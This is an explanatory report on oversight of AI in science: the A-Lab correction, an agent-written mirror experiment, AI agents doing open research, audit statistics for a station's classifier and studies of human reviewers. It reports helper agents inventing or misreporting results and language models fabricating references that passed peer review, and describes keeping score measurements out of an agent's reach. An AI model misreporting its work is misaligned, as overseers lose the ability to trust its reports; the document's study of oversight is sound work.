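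*Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab article in January 2026, more than two years after the original. A-Lab's developers explain in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The article's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

They also changed the count. They removed one compound because it had mistakenly been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They then analysed the patterns again by hand, and other scientists reviewed this work. The result confirmed 36 of the 40 and left four inconclusive, because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from other known substances. The success rate is now 63 percent. (These are not the same 36 products that Leeman and colleagues examined, although the number is the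 same.)

In the new manual analysis, Szymanski and colleagues checked whether known substances could explain each pattern, the test that Leeman and colleagues had found missing. For the 36 successes, they report that only a model containing the target gave a satisfactory fit, but they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The correction therefore supports the claim that A-Lab usually made roughly what it set out to make. It does not show that any of the 36 was new to science, the claim that had made the 2023 article remarkable.

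Writing down beforehand what counted as "new" and what evidence would prove it could have prevented much of this dispute. Despite the correction, the one-line summary under the article's abstract on PubMed Central still credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

### Mirrors that failed the same way twice

In the sputtering experiment, the agent wrote recipes for X-ray mirrors, but people did not let it judge the resulting mirrors. The coating machine's safety layer checked whether each recipe was well formed and permitted. This layer has no model of how a film grows, so it cannot predict whether a recipe will produce a good mirror.

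Each mirror was a stack of 30 double layers of ruthenium and carbon. The thickness of one double layer, called the period, determines which X-rays the mirror reflects at which angle. The target period was 6.85 nanometres. The researchers measured the period by X-ray reflectivity, which records how strongly a mirror reflects at different angles and gives the period directly from the positions of the peaks. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* reports that, before making any mirror, the researchers decided that the average period could differ from the target by at most 3 percent. Earlier mirrors made with the same timings had varied by 1.7 percent, so a much tighter limit would have tested random variation in the machine as well as the recipe.

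| Mirror | Recipe | Average period (nm) | Difference from target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the laboratory's old calibration | 8.254 | 20.5% | Fail |
| 2 | Same recipe | 8.191 | 19.6% | Fail |
| 3 | First correction | 6.695 | 2.26% | Pass |
| 4 | Second correction | 6.796 | 0.79% | Pass |

The first two mirrors differed by only 0.8 percent, so a reviewer who compared them with each other would have found excellent reliability, although both were about a fifth too thick. The recipe had passed every software check, but the calibration was wrong, and carbon was building up about 30 percent faster than the laboratory's records indicated. Because the error was the same both times, the agent could largely correct it after seeing the measurements.

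The agent could not choose or alter the measurements that determined its score, because a person entered them and the agent's account could access only its own project. A-Lab had no such separation during its 17 days of operation.

Fixing the limit in advance also settled an awkward case. The third mirror passed on its average period, but its first double layer was 3.23 percent too thin. If the researchers had chosen the measure afterwards, they could have justified passing or failing it.

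A pass applies only to the quantities checked, however. Beneath the double layers, each mirror has a ruthenium layer that helps them stick to the glass. This layer was supposed to be 19.7 nanometres thick, but in all four mirrors it was only about 13. Two of the mirrors still passed, because the limit covered only the period and the number of reflection peaks. If the thickness of this layer had mattered to a user, defective mirrors would have passed.

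A message that a command succeeded does not show that the product is good. In one run, the operator forgot to insert the glass, but the machine still completed every step. A thickness measurement the same day showed that the holder was empty. The software can also accept a command and then fail to carry it out, so the agent has to check the machine's state afterwards.

The experiment tested only four mirrors, all of one type. The lead researcher owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper reports the software's defects in detail. A planned comparison mirror from a human-written recipe was never made, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person using the same outdated calibration would have done better.

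### Research questions without an answer key

An open research question has no known value to compare an answer with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore had an agent's work reviewed by people who had already spent months on the same question. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of language model credit and additional computing power. One of each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference.

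The first question was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The second was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

Neither reviewer objected to the engineering. The agents had run hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in their computing environment and written code that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the papers more convincing. Helper agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

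The reviewers objected to the conclusions and to how the agents had reached them. In the paper on personas, the agent seemed to have picked the main traits by hand, its training dataset was small and poorly justified, and one of its measures was possibly circular. The reviewer thought the agent had made the choices after the fact. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the prose hard to follow and saw little original contribution.

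Rerunning the agents' code would not have revealed any of this, because it would only reproduce the failed test of six signals and provide no evidence about a seventh.

The agents also used AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the same criticisms. One pointed out that testing six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out others. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although both agents had more than half of their language-model budget left.

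AI review might therefore be useful for finding problems. But since both papers were poor, the experiment does not show whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper it was given. Testing this would require giving it some good papers as well. A classifier test that contains only faulty readings has the same flaw, since a program that flags everything would get full marks.

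The human verdicts have limits too. The reviewers assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their own group were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the result was specific to one model. Each review took an expert days, so a facility could use this check for an important paper but not for every output.

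### How many outputs to check

A station can check only a sample of the readings its classifier does not flag. Suppose a share *p* of these readings is faulty. The chance that *n* randomly chosen readings are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Staff who find no fault can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any fault rate that would produce such a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. The upper limit is therefore the value of *p* at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

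n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit is about 3/n, the rule already applied to the assistant's test tasks. For a limit of 1 percent, the exact formula gives 298.1, so staff need 299 checks that find no errors.

The sample must be random and come from the whole period. If staff checked 299 consecutive hours in June, the sample would cover less than two weeks and include no frost.

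### When a good classifier fails the audit

At the invented station, 0.21 percent of the unflagged readings are faulty, about a fifth of the 1 percent limit. The chance of finding at least one fault among 299 readings is nevertheless

1 − 0.9979²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.47

If staff pass the classifier only when the sample contains no faults, they will fail it almost half the time, although it easily meets the limit. They might then spend weeks retraining it unnecessarily, or decide that one fault "doesn't really count", which is the kind of after-the-fact decision the ICOS clause is meant to prevent.

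A better rule allows a few faults in a larger sample. Each row below gives the same assurance, that a classifier with a true fault rate of 1 percent would pass at most 5 percent of the time. The times listed assume five minutes per reading.

| Faults allowed | Readings to check | Time | Chance that the station's classifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 25 hours | 53% |
| 1 | 473 | 39 hours | 74% |
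| 2 | 628 | 52 hours | 85% |
| 3 | 773 | 64 hours | 92% |

Staff have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 readings, find one fault, and then check another 174 to try to pass under the second row. A classifier with a true fault rate of 1 percent then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5 to about 7.6 percent. Some sampling plans allow a second stage but set stricter limits to compensate.

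A limit of 1 percent is also too lax for this station. One percent of the unflagged readings is about 95 faults, which would raise the average by almost 0.05 ppm, more than twice what staff had agreed to tolerate. Their own limit of 40 missed faults is about 0.42 percent of the unflagged readings. To show that the rate is below this, staff would have to check 714 readings and find no faults, and the classifier would pass such an audit only about 22 percent of the time. Allowing some faults in the audit would improve its chances, but distinguishing a rate of 0.21 percent from 0.42 percent with any confidence would require thousands of checks.

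Testing the classifier on known faults takes much less work than a random audit. Staff could test it on 100 known faults and pass it if it misses no more than 13. A classifier that misses 20 percent of faults, the most they tolerate, would pass about 5 percent of the time, while one that misses 10 percent, like theirs, would pass about 88 percent of the time. The random audit is still necessary because it can find kinds of fault missing from the test set. The station could run the test on known faults before each new approval, spread 299 random checks over the year, and look for more faults of the same kind whenever a check finds one.

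All these figures hold only if the person checking a reading recognises any fault in it. If the reviewer missed half of the faults, 299 checks that found none would rule out only fault rates above 2 percent.

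## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The rules of ICOS, ACTRIS and CERN make sense only if a person who reviews an output usually notices when it is wrong. At the invented station, the reviewer examines the 474 readings the classifier flagged, of which 180 are faulty and 294 are sound. In the example so far, the reviewer rejects every faulty reading. Suppose instead that the reviewer releases 80 percent of the sound readings and 5 percent of the faulty ones.

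| Readings | Released | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, flagged | 9 | 171 |
| Sound, flagged | 235 | 59 |
| Faulty, not flagged | 20 | 0 |
| Sound, not flagged | 9,506 | 0 |
| Total | 9,770 | 230 |

The released data contain 29 faulty readings and are missing 59 good ones. The faulty readings raise the average by 29 × 5 / 9,770, or about 0.015 ppm, which is within the 0.02 ppm that staff tolerate.

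If staff had rejected every flagged reading without checking it, they would have released only 20 faulty readings but lost 294 good ones. Compared with that, the reviewer released nine more faulty readings and saved 235 good ones, in 39.5 hours of work. The review is probably worthwhile if the false flags cluster in unusual weather, because losing the readings from every frosty night would also distort the record.

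Staff tolerate 40 missed faults and the classifier misses 20, so the reviewer can release at most 20 of the 180 flagged faults, or 11 percent. The 5 percent in the example is invented, and research on how people search for errors gives some reason to doubt that a real reviewer would do as well.

### Rare faults

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), using images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Observers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" gradually spend less time on each search.

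People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that people who had just been trained for the job were still more likely to miss rare targets.

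At the station, 38 percent of the flagged readings are faulty, so a reviewer who checks them finds faults often. Faults are much rarer in the random audit of unflagged readings, where only about one in 476 is faulty. An auditor who misses 30 percent of the faults needs 427 checks that find no fault to rule out fault rates above 1 percent, instead of the 299 needed by an auditor who misses none.

Laboratory searches are much faster than the station's five minutes per reading, and this speed explains some of the misses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to find tools among other objects, and average response times were under three seconds. When 2 percent of the images contained a tool, people who could not change their answers missed 31 percent of the tools, while those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed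 10 percent. Many had seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong button.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the rarity of abnormalities causes many misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that trained radiologists are susceptible too. A slower pace also doesn't prevent boredom. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

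### Wrong advice from a machine

Unlike the prevalence effect, which occurs with or without AI, *automation bias* occurs only when a machine gives advice. It is the tendency to accept that advice too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described it in aviation.

The review also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the shares were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Because the AI was fictitious and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong,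 these figures do not show how often radiologists err with a real product.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

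Physicians who were offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning across six cases, while those offered wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some may not have seen the errors.

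The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with a faulty assistant do worse than physicians with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below their unaided level. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. By that logic, a station scientist would be more likely to accept a subtle error in generated code than a false reference that takes a minute to look up.

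Reviewers catch many errors in some settings. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5 percent of responses from AMIE, a medical model. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified such details in most cases, and the cardiologists and the model together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the inventions as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5 percent is based on what cardiologists reported, so it may leave out inventions nobody noticed.

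For the station's flagged readings, automation bias mainly leads to the loss of good data, because a reviewer who trusts the classifier too much will reject sound readings that it flagged. If reviewers rescued 40 percent of the wrongly flagged readings instead of 80 percent, the station would lose 176 good readings instead of 59, but the number of faults in the record would not rise. In the random audit, excessive trust lets faults through, because the classifier has labelled every audited reading "sound". An auditor who can see that label may miss a fault both because faults are rare and because the classifier has already passed the reading.

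### When a person improves on the machine

A reviewer who is fooled by some wrong advice may still correct other errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined the overall effect by combining 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and both together.

They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

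| Combination of people and AI, compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that create content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, but the gain there rests on only 34 results and may be due to chance. The difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

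The last two rows matter most for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with two tasks that used the same experimental design and an AI that was 73 percent accurate in both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, so their involvement made the AI's results worse. When identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

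A facility should therefore find out how well its reviewer judges readings without the AI. A technician who knows the inlet and can check the raw data may judge a suspicious reading better than the classifier does. If the technician does worse than the classifier, the review may satisfy the ICOS policy but make the data less accurate.

Giving people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this is because the participants had little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out after each case whether they had been right. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases.

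When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results, explanations without such feedback were associated with losses (*g* = −0.31), and explanations with feedback were associated with gains (*g* = 0.30). The gain is uncertain (interval −0.18 to 0.48). No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Still, the station could easily tell its reviewer whenever a flask sample or an inlet inspection later shows that a decision was wrong.

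### Invented references that passed peer review

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of radiologists, physicians, students and airport screeners. Published papers provide some evidence about scientists at work, because language models invent references and anyone can later check whether a reference exists.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) presents an audit of computing-education papers published by the Association for Computing Machinery. The researchers used a computer analysis to flag suspicious references, then checked them by hand. Most were real works with incorrect details or other ordinary irregularities, but 30 references, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, contained fabricated information. Most of these 30 came from one 2026 conference, where 2.3 percent of the papers had at least one such reference.

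The figures for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, vary more. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025, and its staff checked what the software flagged. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1 percent of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate from Russinovich and colleagues, who found two or more likely fabricated references in about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security. Automated checks can wrongly flag a real but poorly indexed work as invented, which might explain part of the gap.

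These audits do not give a miss rate because they count only the fabrications that got through review. Reviewers do seem to stop some. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that papers with suspicious references made up a larger share of submissions to computational-linguistics conferences than of accepted papers. But only about a fifth of the submissions were public, and those may not be typical.

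The audits are also weak evidence about what scientists can notice. Checking a reference is easy, but most reviewers probably never tried, because they saw their job as judging the argument. The authors had more reason to check and had missed the same errors. A facility's instruction to "review the output" is therefore too vague. Someone has to specify what to check, and software can do some of the checking. It can check references for a few cents per paper.

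A radiologist's miss rate is not a reliable estimate of a station scientist's. The scientist has more time for each reading and can look at other measurements, but may do the review as one chore among many, without the training or monitoring that airport screeners receive. The prevalence effect and automation bias have each appeared in several professions, so they probably affect scientists too, but the size of either effect at a research infrastructure is unknown.

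### Green's argument and the EDPS list

If reviewers often miss errors, a rule requiring human review might be worse than no rule. Ben Green argued in 2022 that oversight rules can legitimise faulty systems, because institutions are more willing to adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected if a person is supposed to check it. The rules can also shift blame when the system causes harm, because the institution can then blame the reviewer rather than those who built or bought the system.

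The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which cites Green's work, makes a related criticism in its 2025 paper on automated decisions. The paper lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight. Two are about the technology, namely that systems stay within the expected conditions and that they hand unusual cases to a person. The other ten are about people and how they work with machines.

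| Flawed assumption | The example given by the EDPS |
|---|---|
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers on the UK's 2020 exam grades had no power to change how the regulator applied its algorithm |
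| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a flight-control system |
| Operators have the means to override the system | Some managers of Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's advice program for cancer treatment |
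| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training to interpret a score for the risk of partner violence |
| Operators are able to do the task | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when the car killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff, under pressure to issue debt notices quickly, often did not review them properly |

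The EDPS picked these cases because oversight had failed in them, so they show how it can fail but not how often. Most are about decisions that affect someone's life, and some, like the Boeing system, involve ordinary automation rather than AI. The same paper describes a more systematic study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a program designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

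Green's argument is strongest where oversight replaces testing. If the station bought a classifier that misses half of the faults and justified this by having a technician examine every flag, the technician could do nothing about the 100 faults the classifier did not flag. The ICOS clause partly guards against this by requiring limits. A classifier that missed half of the faults would exceed the station's 20 percent limit, however careful the technician was.

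But the clause does not require anyone to test the reviewer. It would be stronger if staff set the limit for the released data, as the invented station did with its 0.02 ppm, because the limit would then cover the combined errors of the classifier and the reviewer. The EDPS would keep human oversight, but it wants organisations to give reviewers time, training and authority, and to test the systems thoroughly before relying on people to catch the remaining errors.

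### Planted errors

Planting errors is one way to test whether a reviewer catches them. Many countries already require such tests at airports, where software inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage and then displays a message telling the screener it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

Planting targets can also make people better at searching. In one of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, 32 students looked for the letters T and O among similar shapes. With planted targets and immediate feedback, they found 75.6 percent of the real targets, compared with 68.0 percent without them. False alarms did not increase significantly. But in another experiment, where all the planted targets were of one type, people got no better at finding the type that was never planted.

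Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen the images.

At the station, staff could plant 100 known faults among the flagged readings over the year, using a copy of the data to keep them out of the record. The reviewer would pass if they wrongly released no more than five. A reviewer who releases 11 percent of faults, the most the station can accept, would pass only about 3 percent of the time, while one who releases 5 percent would pass about 62 percent of the time. The extra checking would take a little over eight hours. The planted faults should include leaks,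 frost and power failures in realistic proportions, or the reviewer may become good at spotting only leaks.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who does not know the AI's answer cannot defer to it. The station could mix the 474 flagged readings with 474 randomly chosen unflagged ones and hide which are which. About 19 percent of the mixture would be faulty, so faults would no longer be rare. The unflagged half would also serve as the random audit, since 473 checks that find at most one fault are enough to rule out a fault rate above 1 percent. Checking the unflagged readings would add 39.5 hours of work.

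The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements with a statistical formula reliably gives better results than either alone. This supports keeping the two judgements separate, but a person who has already decided may not weigh the AI's answer as well as a formula does, and may instead defend their first opinion.

Staff can also show the reviewer how far to trust the AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points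 higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings helped even though they came from AI, but they would not help with an error that all the models share.

### Second readers and limits on workload

A second reviewer catches some of what the first one misses, provided that they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose a second reviewer checks the 244 flagged readings that the first one wants to release, and the station releases only those that both approve. If their errors are independent, the number of flagged faults it releases falls from nine to fewer than one. But the second reviewer also rejects some good readings, so the station loses 106 of them instead of 59, and the second check takes another 20 hours. The 20 faults that the classifier missed stay in the record because neither reviewer sees them.

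In practice, reviewers are unlikely to miss errors independently, since a subtle error is hard for everyone to see. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it did not. The fabricated references at NeurIPS each got past at least three reviewers, perhaps because each reviewer assumed that checking references was someone else's job. A second reader needs a separate task, or at least a separate record of their decisions.

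Limiting reviewers' workload has the most intuitive appeal but little experimental support. Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been answering about a quarter of a second faster before a miss than before a correct detection. But according to Becker and colleagues, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the prevalence effect. The EDPS bases its argument for sufficient review time mainly on cases such as the Polish job centres, where advisers had too much work to question the program's classifications. Too little time can evidently make review meaningless, but giving reviewers more time does not guarantee that they will pay attention.

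The station can at least spread the work. Its 474 flags come from almost fourteen months of readings, or about 35 a month. A technician can check a month's flags in roughly three hours, split into short sessions. If staff leave all the flags until the week before a data release, checking them takes the entire working week, and the last hundred readings will probably get less attention than the first.

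If tests with planted faults show that the reviewer releases more than 11 percent of faults even under good conditions, the station would do better to reject all flagged readings automatically until it finds a better reviewer. It would lose 294 good readings but stay within its limit on faults, and the technician could spend the 39.5 hours on the random audit instead.
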